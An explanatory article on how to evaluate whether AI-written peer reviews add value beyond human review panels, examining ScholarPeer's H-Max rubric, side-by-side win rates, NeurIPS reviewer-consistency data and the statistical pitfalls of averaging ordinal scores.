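# How to judge whether an AI-generated peer review adds value over expert human reviewers

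## What does it mean for an AI review to add value?

Peer review is the critical assessment of a scientific manuscript by experts, usually from outside the staff of the journal or conference deciding whether to publish it. An editor sends the manuscript to a human panel, typically two to four researchers from the field. Each writes a review of its strengths and weaknesses, often with a score or a recommendation to accept or reject, and the authors reply, revise or submit the paper elsewhere. Around 2023, language models began to read whole manuscripts and write credible reviews, as Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* Many researchers have since compared these AI reviews with those by human experts.

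A review can help an editor decide on a paper and help the authors improve it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) lists both uses in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, while conceding that the value of peer review "is widely debated". Springer's *Peer reviewer guidance* for its Discover journals puts the editor's decision first and the authors' revision second. A review can serve one use without serving the other. If a reviewer points out that someone else has already published the main result, that may settle the decision without giving the authors anything they can fix. Twenty suggestions for clearer figures would help the authors but not change the decision. In *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng describe an AI reviewer they built only for authors, after hearing of a student whose paper was rejected six times in three years. They found that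 the human reviews in that case focused more on judging the paper's worth than on giving constructive feedback.

An AI reviewer is a language model with its instructions and any tools, such as web search. An AI review is what it writes, without human editing. The simplest AI reviewer is a model given a single prompt and the paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built a far more elaborate one for the 2026 meeting of AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It assessed each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness, significance), using a Python interpreter to test mathematics and code, and web search to find related literature. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for less than a dollar each.

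### Four claims

Someone who calls AI reviews "good" may mean any of four things:

1. Resemblance: the AI review is like the human reviews of the same paper, in its score, its verdict or the points it raises.
2. Quality: the AI review is as good as a human review, or better.
3. Addition: the AI review gives the author or editor something that the human panel had not already given.
4. Outcome: papers or decisions turn out better when an AI review is part of the process.

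A little notation keeps quality and addition apart. Let V(...) stand for the value of one or more reviews to a particular reader, either the author or the editor. The claim of quality is about the sign of

V(AI) − V(one human)

and the claim of addition is about the sign of

V(panel + AI) − V(panel).

"Added value" means the second expression, the value of the human reviews with the AI review minus their value without it. Either difference can be positive while the other is not. As a crude measure, suppose V counts the distinct sound problems that a set of reviews identifies, and each of three human reviewers finds two problems with no overlap, for a total of six. An AI review that repeats four of the six exceeds any single human review by 4 − 2 = 2 but adds 6 − 6 = 0 to the panel. An AI review that contains only one sound problem, which all three humans missed, differs from each human review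 by 1 − 2 = −1 but adds 7 − 6 = 1. An editor who chose between these two AI reviews by their individual quality would therefore pick the one that adds nothing to the panel.

Counted this way, the value an AI review adds also shrinks, or at best stays the same, as the panel grows. The same AI review may add a good deal for a journal that could find only one referee and very little for a journal that found four. The added value also depends on whether the panel already has an AI review. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 60 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Average text similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. If two reviews are nearly identical, the second adds little, but these figures are only a rough guide because text similarity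 picks up shared phrasing as well as shared substance.

Counting sound problems leaves out the burden a review puts on its readers. Authors must spend time refuting a false claim, and a long list of trivial points can hide the serious one. If V includes this burden, an AI review can have some value alone but still make the panel's reviews less valuable overall when added to them. Li (2026) makes this point about ordinary journal reviewing, where authors have to answer every comment, in *Is AI review better than human review?*, and reports seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper.

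A voluntary survey at the AAAI conference gave stronger evidence that AI reviews were good than that they added to the human reviews. Every paper received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, alongside at least two human ones. The survey drew 5,834 responses, and participants rated the AI reviews above the human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the widest margins for identifying technical errors and raising points not previously considered. But when asked whether the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, 34.4% of authors agreed and 37.6% disagreed. Among committee members, 13.8% said it changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed. Even 13.8% is a real effect for such a cheap review, but the survey could not show whether those changes were for the better, and all respondents knew which review the AI had written.

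A study can also support both claims if it measures them separately. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. For the strongest AI reviewer, built on GPT-5.2, an average of 60.0% of criticisms per paper were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. These percentages measure quality. Kim and colleagues measured addition separately and found that 26% of AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review.

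The claim about outcomes has the least evidence. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, but say they did not measure how much the later revisions improved the papers. Their data are also better suited to comparing the quality of AI and human reviews than to testing what an AI review adds to a human panel, because all but 10 of the 124 submissions had only one human review. Li went through about twenty papers on AI reviewing and found no study of how AI reviews affect a standard review cycle in a realistic setting.

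### Agreement with human verdicts

Resemblance to human reviewers is the easiest claim to test because some conferences publish human scores and decisions. A researcher can correlate those scores with an AI reviewer's, or count how often the AI reviewer predicts acceptance correctly, without asking an expert to read anything. High agreement doesn't show that the AI's reviews are good, add anything to human reviews, or improve outcomes, partly because human verdicts are themselves so unstable.

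The evidence for that instability comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the programme in 2014, went back over the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the repeat of 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

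| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if both committees had accepted at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Overall disagreement was lower, at roughly a quarter of all papers, only because both committees rejected most papers. An AI reviewer scored by its accuracy on accept/reject decisions could therefore match a human committee's score by rejecting every paper unread. In 2021 the second committee agreed with the first on 77.0% of papers. The average acceptance rate was 22.7%, so rejecting everything would have agreed with a committee on 77.3%.

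Not all of this disagreement was error. Many of the papers were borderline, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated near-misses as agreement, the 23.0% fell to 16.0%. But some of the variation is built into the scores. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each reviewer's score as a sum of three parts,

score = *f* + *b* + *e*,

where *f* is the quality of the paper as all its reviewers see it, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and *e* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With *b* removed, the shared part accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation, and two reviewers' scores for the same paper should correlate at about 0.50. It follows that an AI reviewer that knew *f* exactly would still correlate with a single human's adjusted score at only √0.50, about 0.71. A higher figure would mean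 that it had learned to imitate one person's taste.

Even if the human verdict were perfectly stable, agreement with it would not show that decisions were good. As Cortes and Lawrence put it, "Consistency does not imply correctness." Two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree every time. Seven years after the 2014 conference, the scores of accepted papers had no significant correlation with their citations (0.05), although rejected papers with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations are a rough proxy for merit. Agreement between AI reviewers does not imply correctness either. Baumann and colleagues found that AI scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and at 0.15 with human scores.

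For addition, agreement is closer to a warning sign. An AI reviewer that always reproduced the panel's verdict would give the editor no new information about the verdict at all. Whatever it added would have to lie in its reasons, and scores do not show reasons. One reviewer may reject a paper for a faulty proof and another for ignoring earlier work, with the same number at the top of both reviews. Such divergence is common among humans. Fiske and Fogg reported in 1990 that two independent reviews of a paper typically had no critical point in common, a result cited in *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?*

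An AI review can add value by disagreeing with human reviewers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior committee members about papers on which the NeurIPS committees had split. Some of the splits occurred because one committee had found close prior work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. If an AI reviewer caught such a problem and the human panel did not, scoring the AI by its agreement with the panel would penalize it for a useful finding.

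### An invented case

In an invented example, a paper presents a machine-learning model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. Three human reviewers make four criticisms between them, all fair. An AI reviewer also makes four.

| | Criticism | Who raises it | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | The sample is small | Human panel | Yes |
| Q | A comparison with an existing method is missing | Human panel and AI | Yes |
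| R | The description of the method is unclear | Human panel | Yes |
| S | The conclusion is overstated | Human panel | Yes |
| T | Test data leaked into training | AI | Yes |
| U | The error bars are absent | AI | No, they are present |
| V | There is a typing error | AI | Yes |

(V alone is the typing error; V followed by brackets is still the value of a set of reviews.)

T, which none of the three human reviewers noticed, is the serious one. Researchers hold test data back to measure how well a model does on cases outside its training data. If some of those test cases were in the training data, the reported accuracy is probably too high, and the main result may not hold up in a proper test.

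The AI review does badly when judged by its resemblance to the panel's reviews. Its coverage, the share of the panel's criticisms that it also raised, is one in four. Some matching schemes also count its other points against it. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model rates the similarity of every human comment to every AI comment from 0 to 1. A human comment is a hit if its best match scores at least 0.35 and a miss otherwise, and an AI comment that no human made is a "false alarm". Q would be a hit, P, R and S would be misses, and T would be a false alarm, along with the untrue U and the trivial V. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) instead measures coverage, which doesn't penalize the review for T but gives it no credit either.

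Whether the AI review is better than one of the human reviews depends on how heavily a judge weighs T against U, and on which human review the judge compares it with. The AI review adds T to the panel, but this gain is reduced by the time the authors spend showing that the error bars are there. The typing error hardly matters either way, and the authors already had Q on their list. The outcome still depends on whether the authors rerun the experiment with clean data and whether the editor waits for the result.

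Researchers compare reviews like these in three ways. In individual scoring, a judge scores one review on a rubric, such as the H-Max score in *ScholarPeer* (2026), which includes how well the review assesses the paper's significance and how constructive it is. In a side-by-side comparison, a judge reads two reviews of the same paper and picks the better one. In scoring by criticism, a judge decides whether each criticism is true, whether it matters and whether a human reviewer had already made it. This last method assesses T and U separately, while the first two combine them into one overall judgment.

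## How is an AI review scored against the best human review?

*ScholarPeer*, a paper by researchers at Google, introduced the H-Max score to test an AI reviewer of the same name. The reviewer divides its work among several copies of a language model. One summarises the paper under review, others search the web for related work and turn it into a short history of the field, and another looks for existing methods and datasets that the paper's comparisons should have included. The system then asks and answers about ten probing questions about the paper and writes its review from the answers. This takes roughly 20 calls to the model, compared with one for the simplest AI reviewer. The researchers compared ScholarPeer with other AI reviewers, but they also wanted to know whether its reviews added anything to what expert human reviewers had already said.

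### The procedure

Each human judge received a paper, the human reviews that the paper had actually received, and two AI reviews from different systems, with nothing to show which system had written which. The judge then worked in four steps:

1. Scan the paper for its main contribution, method and claims.
2. Read the human reviews to establish the expert baseline, noting what the humans caught and what they might have missed.
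3. Score each AI review from 1 to 10 against that baseline.
4. Compare the two AI reviews directly and pick the better one, or call a tie.

Only the third step produces H-Max scores. The fourth produces win rates, on which ScholarPeer also did well.

A judge gives each AI review five scores. Technical accuracy measures whether its statements about the paper are true, and a major invented detail should lower this score however well the review reads. Constructive value measures whether the authors could act on the advice, so naming an experiment and a dataset to run it on scores higher than asking for "more experiments". Analytical depth measures whether the review questions the paper's assumptions or discusses the paper only superficially. Novelty and significance measures whether the review places the paper correctly in the literature, and the judge ignores anything published after the paper's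 submission. The overall score reflects how useful the judge finds the review as a whole.

Human experts scored reviews of only 100 papers. For the full dataset, the researchers used an AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, after finding a moderate correlation between its scores and the experts'. Its prompt has more steps than the experts' guidelines. The judge must identify the strongest points in the human reviews, then list the points that only the AI review raised and those that only the human reviews raised. It must check each difference against quotations from the paper, or against a web search for questions of novelty, and give its reasons before each score. The prompt labels the human reviews "Ground Truth", even though the comparison is meant to find what they lack.

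The human judges had less information to work with. Someone who has only scanned a paper can recognise a review that looks thorough, but will struggle to confirm the kind of finding the top scores are meant for, such as test data leaking into training.

### The levels

The researchers gave human judges six bands and the AI judge ten separate levels.

| Score | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
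| 10 | 9–10: finds a critical flaw, a theoretical connection or vital earlier work that every human reviewer missed | Finds something that would change the decision on the paper, in either direction |
| 9 | | Shows the contribution in a new light, or finds a missing comparison that does so for the results |
| 8 | 7–8: more thorough, more constructive or better supported than the best human review | Much more so, with deep questions or literature that the humans left out |
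| 7 | | Noticeably deeper and more constructive |
| 6 | Slightly more polished, or makes one extra minor point | The same, or is better structured |
| 5 | Covers the same major points in similar depth | The same |
| 4 | 3–4: valid, but less nuanced or specific | Valid but generic |
| 3 | | Valid but vague, with little to act on |
| 2 | 1–2: misses critical points, invents details or is superficial | Contains no falsehoods but is useless |
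| 1 | | Makes a factual error about the paper or cites work that doesn't exist |

The two versions have the same middle levels but differ at the top and bottom. For human judges, false, incomplete and shallow reviews all get the same score in the lowest band. The AI judge has to rank a useless but harmless review above one with a factual error. Read literally, the AI judge's level 1 applies to any factual error, however small, while the guidelines for human judges specify major errors and apply the penalty to technical accuracy.

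Omissions also count differently. A review that misses critical points falls into the lowest band of the human scale, but none of the AI judge's levels clearly fits it. The nearest are level 4, for missing an expert's nuance, and level 2, for overlooking the paper's main innovation. Scores can also differ when an AI review finds important earlier work that no human reviewer mentioned. A human judge would give that review a 9 or 10. The AI judge could justify an 8 for adding literature, a 9 for changing how the results look, or a 10 if the discovery would be fatal to the paper.

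These differences complicate the case for using the AI judge, because the researchers justified it by comparing its scores with human scores given under different definitions. Some of the disagreement between the AI and human scores may come from how the definitions were worded.

### What counts as a 5

Every other level depends on level 5, which *ScholarPeer* defines in three ways. In the guidelines for human judges, 5 means as good as the best single human review of the paper. In the AI judge's prompt, the baseline is the best human review for each aspect, so one reviewer might set it for accuracy and another for constructive value. An earlier step of the same prompt combines the strongest points of all the human reviews into one baseline, as does *ScholarPeer*'s main text. Yoon and Pfister (2026) went back to "best human review" when they announced the system to a wider public in *Improving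 the academic workflow*.

Suppose the first human reviewer of the invented paper on hospital readmissions raised P and Q (the small sample and the missing comparison), the second raised R (the unclear method) and the third raised S (the overstated conclusion). The best single review is probably the first, with two criticisms, while the pooled baseline has all four. An AI review that raised P, Q and R would beat the best single review but fall short of the pool, so it could score above or below 5 depending on which baseline is used. If the second reviewer had explained exactly how to rewrite the method section, that review might be the baseline for constructive value and the first review the baseline for analytical depth.

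The pooled points can't be weaker than the best single review, since they include its best points. An average above 5 is therefore more impressive if the judge used the pool. But the AI judge's prompt contains both the pooled definition and the aspect-by-aspect one, so you can't tell from the scores alone which definition the judge followed.

### Scoring the invented case

The AI review in the invented case made four criticisms, and each fits a different level.

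| Criticism | Matching description | Level |
|---|---|---|
| T: test data leaked into training | A critical flaw that all the humans missed | 9 or 10 |
| V: there is a typing error | One extra minor point | 6 |
| Q: a comparison is missing | The same point as the humans made | 5 |
| U: the error bars are absent (they are present) | A factual error about the paper | 1 or 2 |

The AI review also missed P, R and S. Of these, a human judge is most likely to consider the overstated conclusion critical. If the judge considers any of the three critical, the review belongs in the lowest band for a second reason.

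The rubric has no rule for combining these levels, so two conscientious judges could differ by nine points without misreading the instructions. A judge who scores the review by its best finding will give it a 10, and one who scores it by its worst fault will give it a 1. Averaging the four criticisms gives (10 + 6 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 5.5, or about as good as the best human review, but that score reflects neither the value of T nor the nuisance of U.

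Scoring each dimension separately helps somewhat, because U should lower the score for technical accuracy and T should raise the score for analytical depth. But T is also an accurate technical criticism, so it raises the accuracy score that U lowers, and the overall score still depends on the AI judge's general impression. The published averages suggest that the overall score is not a plain average of the dimension scores. In an earlier version of *ScholarPeer*, CycleReviewer-8B, a small model trained on existing reviews, averaged between 1.90 and 2.28 on the four specific dimensions but only 1.81 overall. ScholarPeer's four averages have a mean of 6.01, and its overall score was 6.14.

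### Results on ICLR submissions

The researchers tested the AI reviewers on DeepReview-13K, a collection of ICLR submissions and their human reviews. The current version of the study covers 1,786 submissions from 2020 to 2025.

| AI reviewer | Average overall H-Max score |
|---|---|
| ScholarPeer | 6.12 |
| Single models with web search | 4.55 to 4.75 |
| Single models without search | 4.34 to 4.52 |

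More than a quarter of ScholarPeer's reviews scored 8 or higher. Adding web search alone to the single models closed only a small part of the gap, so most of ScholarPeer's lead must come from something else, such as the questions it generates about the paper or how it organises what it finds.

The earlier version covered 1,286 submissions from 2024 and 2025 and reported almost the same overall score, 6.14. ScholarPeer's average was lowest for technical accuracy, at 5.79, and highest for novelty and significance, at 6.49, as might be expected of a system built around literature search. The reviewer that Jiang and Ng built for authors came closest, at 5.89 overall, but the researchers could test it on only 50 papers, so the 0.25 gap could easily be chance.

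Taken at face value, a score of 6.12 means the average ScholarPeer review is slightly better than the best human review of the same paper. The comparison between AI reviewers is fairly convincing, because the same judge scored them all on the same scale and the gap is large, but the comparison with human reviewers is much weaker.

The average leaves open how often ScholarPeer does worse than the best human. If a quarter of its reviews scored at least 8, the other three quarters averaged at most (6.12 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75, or about 5.5. Very different patterns fit these figures. Here are two invented ones:

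| Score | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 26% | 26% |
| 7 | 0% | 36% |
| 6 | 34% | 0% |
| 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 38% |
| Average | 6.12 | 6.12 |

Reviewer A always at least equals the best human review, while Reviewer B falls short of it on 38% of papers. That difference would matter a lot to an editor deciding whether to rely on one of them. The study reports a spread of 0.01 for ScholarPeer's average, which is the variation between three runs of the whole test. It shows that the average is repeatable, but not how much the scores vary from paper to paper.

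More seriously, the researchers did not score any human reviews as a control. They could have taken one human review out of each panel, disguised it as an AI review and scored it against the rest. If these human reviews had averaged 4, ScholarPeer's 6.12 would look strong, but if they had averaged 6, its lead over humans would have been only 0.12 points. Without this control, we don't know whether a human-level review would score 5, as intended.

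There is good reason to doubt it. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers repeated the scoring with a second AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| AI reviewer | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarPeer | 6.14 | 8.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, single call | 4.46 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single call | 4.50 | 6.63 |
| DeepReviewer-14B, trained on reviews | 3.69 | 4.36 |
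| CycleReviewer-8B, trained on reviews | 1.81 | 2.08 |

ScholarPeer came first under both judges and stayed above 5, which counts in its favour. But when reviews from a single call to an ordinary model were compared with the same human reviews, Claude rated them worse than the best human review and Gemini rated them clearly better. Subtracting a fixed amount from Gemini's scores would not remove the disagreement, because its average was 0.27 higher than Claude's for the weakest system and 2.37 higher for ScholarPeer.

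### Levels treated as numbers

Averaging the scores also assumes that the levels are equally far apart, which they aren't. Going from 5 to 6 takes one extra minor point, while going from 8 to 9 can require finding something that changes how the results look.

When the steps between levels are unequal in value, average scores can rank two AI reviewers in the wrong order. Suppose each reviews two papers, and the first scores 6 and 6 while the second scores 10 and 1. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But suppose an editor values a minor extra point (a score of 6) at 1, a decisive flaw (10) at 20, and a false claim (1) at −5. The first reviewer's average value is then 1, and the second's is (20 − 5) / 2 = 7.5. If the editor instead valued a false claim at −30, the second reviewer's average would be −5, and the first would rank higher again. The H-Max averages are the same in both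 cases because the scale doesn't measure how much each level is worth to the editor.

This is an old problem with rating scales. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), on the rating of computer-generated text, notes that averaging assumes raters see the levels of a scale as equally spaced. Nobody can verify that assumption, and averaging can reverse the true preference between two systems. The paper cites a 2019 count in which 31 of 38 papers treated such ratings as evenly spaced and only one gave a justification. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke instead recommend an ordered-probit model, which treats quality as continuous and estimates from the data where one level ends and the next begins, so the levels can have different widths. The model would still not supply the editor's values, but it would prevent the level numbers from being used as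 those values by accident.

In practice, averages of ratings often lead to the right conclusion. A different spacing of the levels seems unlikely to overturn the gap between ScholarPeer and CycleReviewer-8B, though it could more easily overturn a small gap. Translating an average back into words is also unreliable, because an average of 6.12 could come from a mixture of brilliant and misleading reviews and does not mean that the typical review was "slightly better".

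Placing the best human review at 5 is also a problem because the middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5. A judge who picked levels at random would, on average, rate AI reviews above the best human review. The low scores of the weaker systems show that Claude did not pick at random, but a judge who drifts towards the middle of the scale when unsure would still drift towards a score that favours the AI.

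An AI judge's score may also depend on the numbers on the scale, not just the descriptions attached to them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* They had seven AI judges rate chatbot answers to various tasks, then reversed the numbers but kept the description of each level, so that the best answers should get the lowest number. A judge that relied only on the descriptions should give the same ratings as before, once they are converted back to the original scale. On a ten-point scale, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own scores exactly 95.6% of the time when nothing changed, but only 62.3% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 74.4% and 58.9%. The study didn't use peer reviews, and scores that didn't match may have differed by only one point. Still, the wording of the two levels may not be the only reason Claude gave a review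 an 8 rather than a 7.

Anchoring the scale in the middle may also affect the scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges a sample answer along with its score on a five-point scale. When the sample had a score between 1 and 4, several judges tended to give other answers similar scores. A sample with full marks did not have this effect and produced the most accurate ratings. H-Max also uses an anchor below full marks, since it gives the judge human reviews to treat as a 5 out of 10. If this anchor has the same effect, it moves the scores of both good and bad reviews towards 5. That couldn't explain an average above 5, and it may make ScholarPeer's lead look smaller than it is.

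### Polish, accuracy and weak panels

A review can score 6 for being slightly more polished than the best human review, yet under the guidelines human judges must also ignore how pretty a review looks and judge its content. Even if polish means clear writing and prettiness means formatting, a judge comparing a tidy AI review with a hurried human one will find them hard to separate. Language models write fluently even when the content is thin. An AI review that made the same points as the best human review, in better prose, could therefore earn a 6, which is most of the way from 5 to ScholarPeer's average of 6.12. The study does not separate the effect of polish on the scores from the effect of substance.

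The technical accuracy scores are also hard to interpret because they are relative to the human reviews. If the best human review contains two false claims and the AI review contains two equally bad ones, the AI review gets a 5. An author who saw that score might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the review was reliable. If the best human review contains no errors, an AI review can't be more accurate, so any score above 5 must be for something else, perhaps a larger number of valid technical criticisms. ScholarPeer's 5.79 for accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how many of its statements were true. Counting the true and false statements would measure this directly.

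The scale also measures different things at different levels. Up to level 8, the judge mainly compares the AI review's quality with that of the best human review. At 9 and 10, at least for human judges, the AI review must contain something that every human reviewer missed. In the earlier example of a panel that found six problems, the AI review that repeated four of them could earn a 7 or 8, while the one with a single new problem might get a 3 or 4 if that problem was an ordinary one. An editor interested in added value would rank those two reviews in the opposite order. The share of ScholarPeer's reviews at 8 or above combines reviews that compare well with the best human review and reviews that add something new, so the share at 9 or 10 would be closer to a measure of added value.

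How easily an AI review reaches 9 or 10 also depends on who else reviewed the paper. Suppose each human reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a certain flaw, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is 0.7² = 0.49 with two reviewers and 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 with four. An AI reviewer that always finds the flaw would then qualify for the top band about twice as often against two reviewers as against four, with no change in its own work. Careless human reviewers also make the top band easier to reach. In the invented case, if just one of the three humans had noticed the leaked test data, T would have earned the AI review at most equal credit for that point.

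A measure of added value should behave this way, but the same behavior makes H-Max a poor measure of how good an AI reviewer is in general. A conference that struggled to find competent referees could report a higher score than a journal with strong referees, even if both used the same AI reviewer.

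## What does a side-by-side comparison of reviews show?

In a side-by-side comparison, the judge picks the better of two reviews or calls a tie, instead of scoring each on a scale. The judge can make this choice once overall or separately for each quality being studied. In *ScholarPeer*, the AI judge chose on the same five dimensions as for the H-Max score. It had the paper, a search tool and two reviews with no names on them. A reviewer's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

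Suppose the judge in the invented case compares the AI review with the first human's. The judge might prefer the human review for accuracy, because the AI made a false claim about the error bars, and the AI review for depth, because of the leaked test data. The judge then has to pick one overall. On the H-Max rubric, this conflict could produce almost any score. The side-by-side comparison produces one of three answers and doesn't record how hard the choice was.

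### Order and ties

Some judges favour whichever review comes first, or whichever comes last. One remedy is to randomise the order, so that each reviewer gets the better position about equally often. Another is to show every pair twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the judge picks the same review both times.

The two remedies can give different win rates for the same judge. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of AI and human reviews. It picks the AI review in 40 pairs and the human review in 20, whichever order they appear in. In the remaining 40, it picks whichever review comes first.

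| Way of counting | AI wins | Human wins | Undecided | AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order (expected result) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Both orders, as a share of all pairs | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% |
| Both orders, as a share of decided pairs | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Both orders, an undecided pair counting as half a win | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% |

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts without favouring a position. If it picks the AI review with a probability of 0.7 at each reading, the AI review wins both readings 0.7² = 49% of the time and the human review wins both 0.3² = 9% of the time. The other 42% of pairs are undecided. Among decided pairs, the AI review's win rate is 49/58, or 84%, although the judge picks it only 70% of the time. Dropping the undecided pairs therefore makes the judge's preference look much stronger than it is, and readers need the number of undecided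 pairs to see this.

Ties that the judge declares cause the same problem. On technical accuracy, ScholarPeer beat a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 42.9% of papers, lost on 26.4%, and tied on 30.7%. You could report this as a win rate of 43%, 62% if you exclude ties, or 58% if you count each tie as half a win. You could also report that ScholarPeer was at least as good on 74% of papers.

The phrase "at least as good as" deserves some suspicion. On the web page for their own AI reviewer, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) report that GPT-5.2's review was at least as good as the best-rated human review on 48.6% of papers. This means the human review was better on the other 51.4%.

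### When a choice is steadier than a score

Judges differ in how strict they are, and a comparison removes that difference. In the model that Cortes and Lawrence used for conference scores, each score is the sum of shared quality *f*, the judge's general leniency *b* and an individual opinion *e*. If one judge scores two reviews, the difference between the scores is

(*f*₁ − *f*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

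and *b* has gone. If different judges score the two reviews, both values of *b* stay in and may be larger than the real difference in quality. *Research Analysis*, a web page about AI reviewers scoring papers, has an example of how large they can get: three AI reviewers averaged 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on the same six-point scale. The newsletter Scalene describes researchers who, for this reason, trained a system to judge papers by showing it pairs and asking which was better.

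So a choice is more consistent than a score when judges vary in strictness or are unsure what a 7 means. The advantage is smaller if every judge scores both reviews, because subtracting one score from the other also removes *b*.

The results in *ScholarPeer* fit this. With Gemini writing the reviews and Claude judging them, ScholarPeer beat DeepReviewer-14B on 90.5% of papers. When the models swapped roles, it won on 90.2%. In the earlier version of the study, by contrast, replacing Claude with Gemini as the judge raised ScholarPeer's average H-Max score by more than two points. The role swap changed the reviewer as well as the judge, so it isn't a clean test of the method.

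The price of this steadiness is that a win rate doesn't measure the size of the gap. Suppose the difference in quality between two reviewers varies from paper to paper along a bell curve, with average *d* and standard deviation *s*. The win rate is then

Φ(*d* / *s*)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. An average lead of half a point with a spread of 0.25 gives Φ(2), or 97.7%. An average lead of three points with a spread of 1.5 gives exactly the same figure. A very high win rate shows that a reviewer is nearly always better, perhaps only by a little.

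A win rate also doesn't show when both reviews are bad. ScholarPeer beat CycleReviewer-8B on 99.6% of papers, but almost any competent review would have beaten CycleReviewer, whose average H-Max score was 1.87, close to the bottom of the scale.

A judge's side-by-side choices can contradict its scores. One system compared with ScholarPeer was Agent Review, which simulates a discussion among several reviewers. For analytical depth, Claude gave ScholarPeer an average H-Max score of 5.85 and gave the version of Agent Review that ran on Claude with web search 4.85. But when Claude compared the two side by side for depth, it preferred Agent Review on 58.8% of papers and ScholarPeer on 29.5%.

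Rare but large wins are unlikely to explain why ScholarPeer has the higher average score but the lower win rate. Even if its losses were all so narrow that the two reviews got equal scores, its wins would have to average 1.00 / 0.295, or 3.4 points, to give it a one-point lead overall. A likelier explanation is that the H-Max judge is also shown the human reviews, and that this changes what it scores as depth. Either way, a lead on one measure does not predict a lead on the other.

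### One AI reviewer against another

All the opponents in ScholarPeer's side-by-side tests were AI reviewers. These are some of its overall results:

| Opponent | ScholarPeer wins | ScholarPeer loses |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer-8B | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 90.5% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single model with search | 70.0% | 29.1% |
| Agent Review, running on Claude with search | 54.9% | 44.6% |
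| The Stanford reviewer that Jiang and Ng built | 54.0% | 46.0% |

Such results help people choose or build an AI reviewer. The researchers removed ScholarPeer's parts one at a time and measured its win rate on 200 papers against AI Scientist v2, an automated research system that can also write reviews. Removing the stage that asks and answers probing questions lowered the win rate from 85% to 59%, while removing the short history of the field lowered it only to 81%.

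None of this can show added value over human reviewers, because the win rate depends only on the sign of V(first AI) − V(second AI), which leaves out the human panel. Both AI reviews might repeat what the panel had already written, or both might be worse than any of the human reviews. In the invented case, a second AI reviewer that restated the panel's four criticisms clearly and without error might well beat the one that found the leaked data but got the error bars wrong, even though the restatement would give the editor nothing new.

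Comparing an AI review with a human review tests their relative quality. To test whether the AI review adds value to a panel's reviews, the judge would need to compare those reviews plus the AI review with the same reviews plus one more human review. Comparing the panel's reviews alone with the same reviews plus the AI review would be too easy a test for the AI review to pass, unless the judge also weighed the time it takes to read the extra review.

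### How many papers are enough?

ScholarPeer's 54% win rate against the Stanford reviewer comes from 50 papers, with 27 wins and 23 losses. If the two were equally good, ScholarPeer would still win 27 or more about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 67%, so the Stanford reviewer may well be better.

The published spread of about one point, like that of the H-Max average, reflects only the variation between repeat runs on the same papers. The choice of 50 papers adds a standard error of about seven points, or √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50). The human experts' comparisons used only 20 papers for each opponent. A reviewer that won 14 of those 20 would have a 70% win rate, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%.

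To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate *p* that differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

decided pairs.

| True win rate | Decided pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
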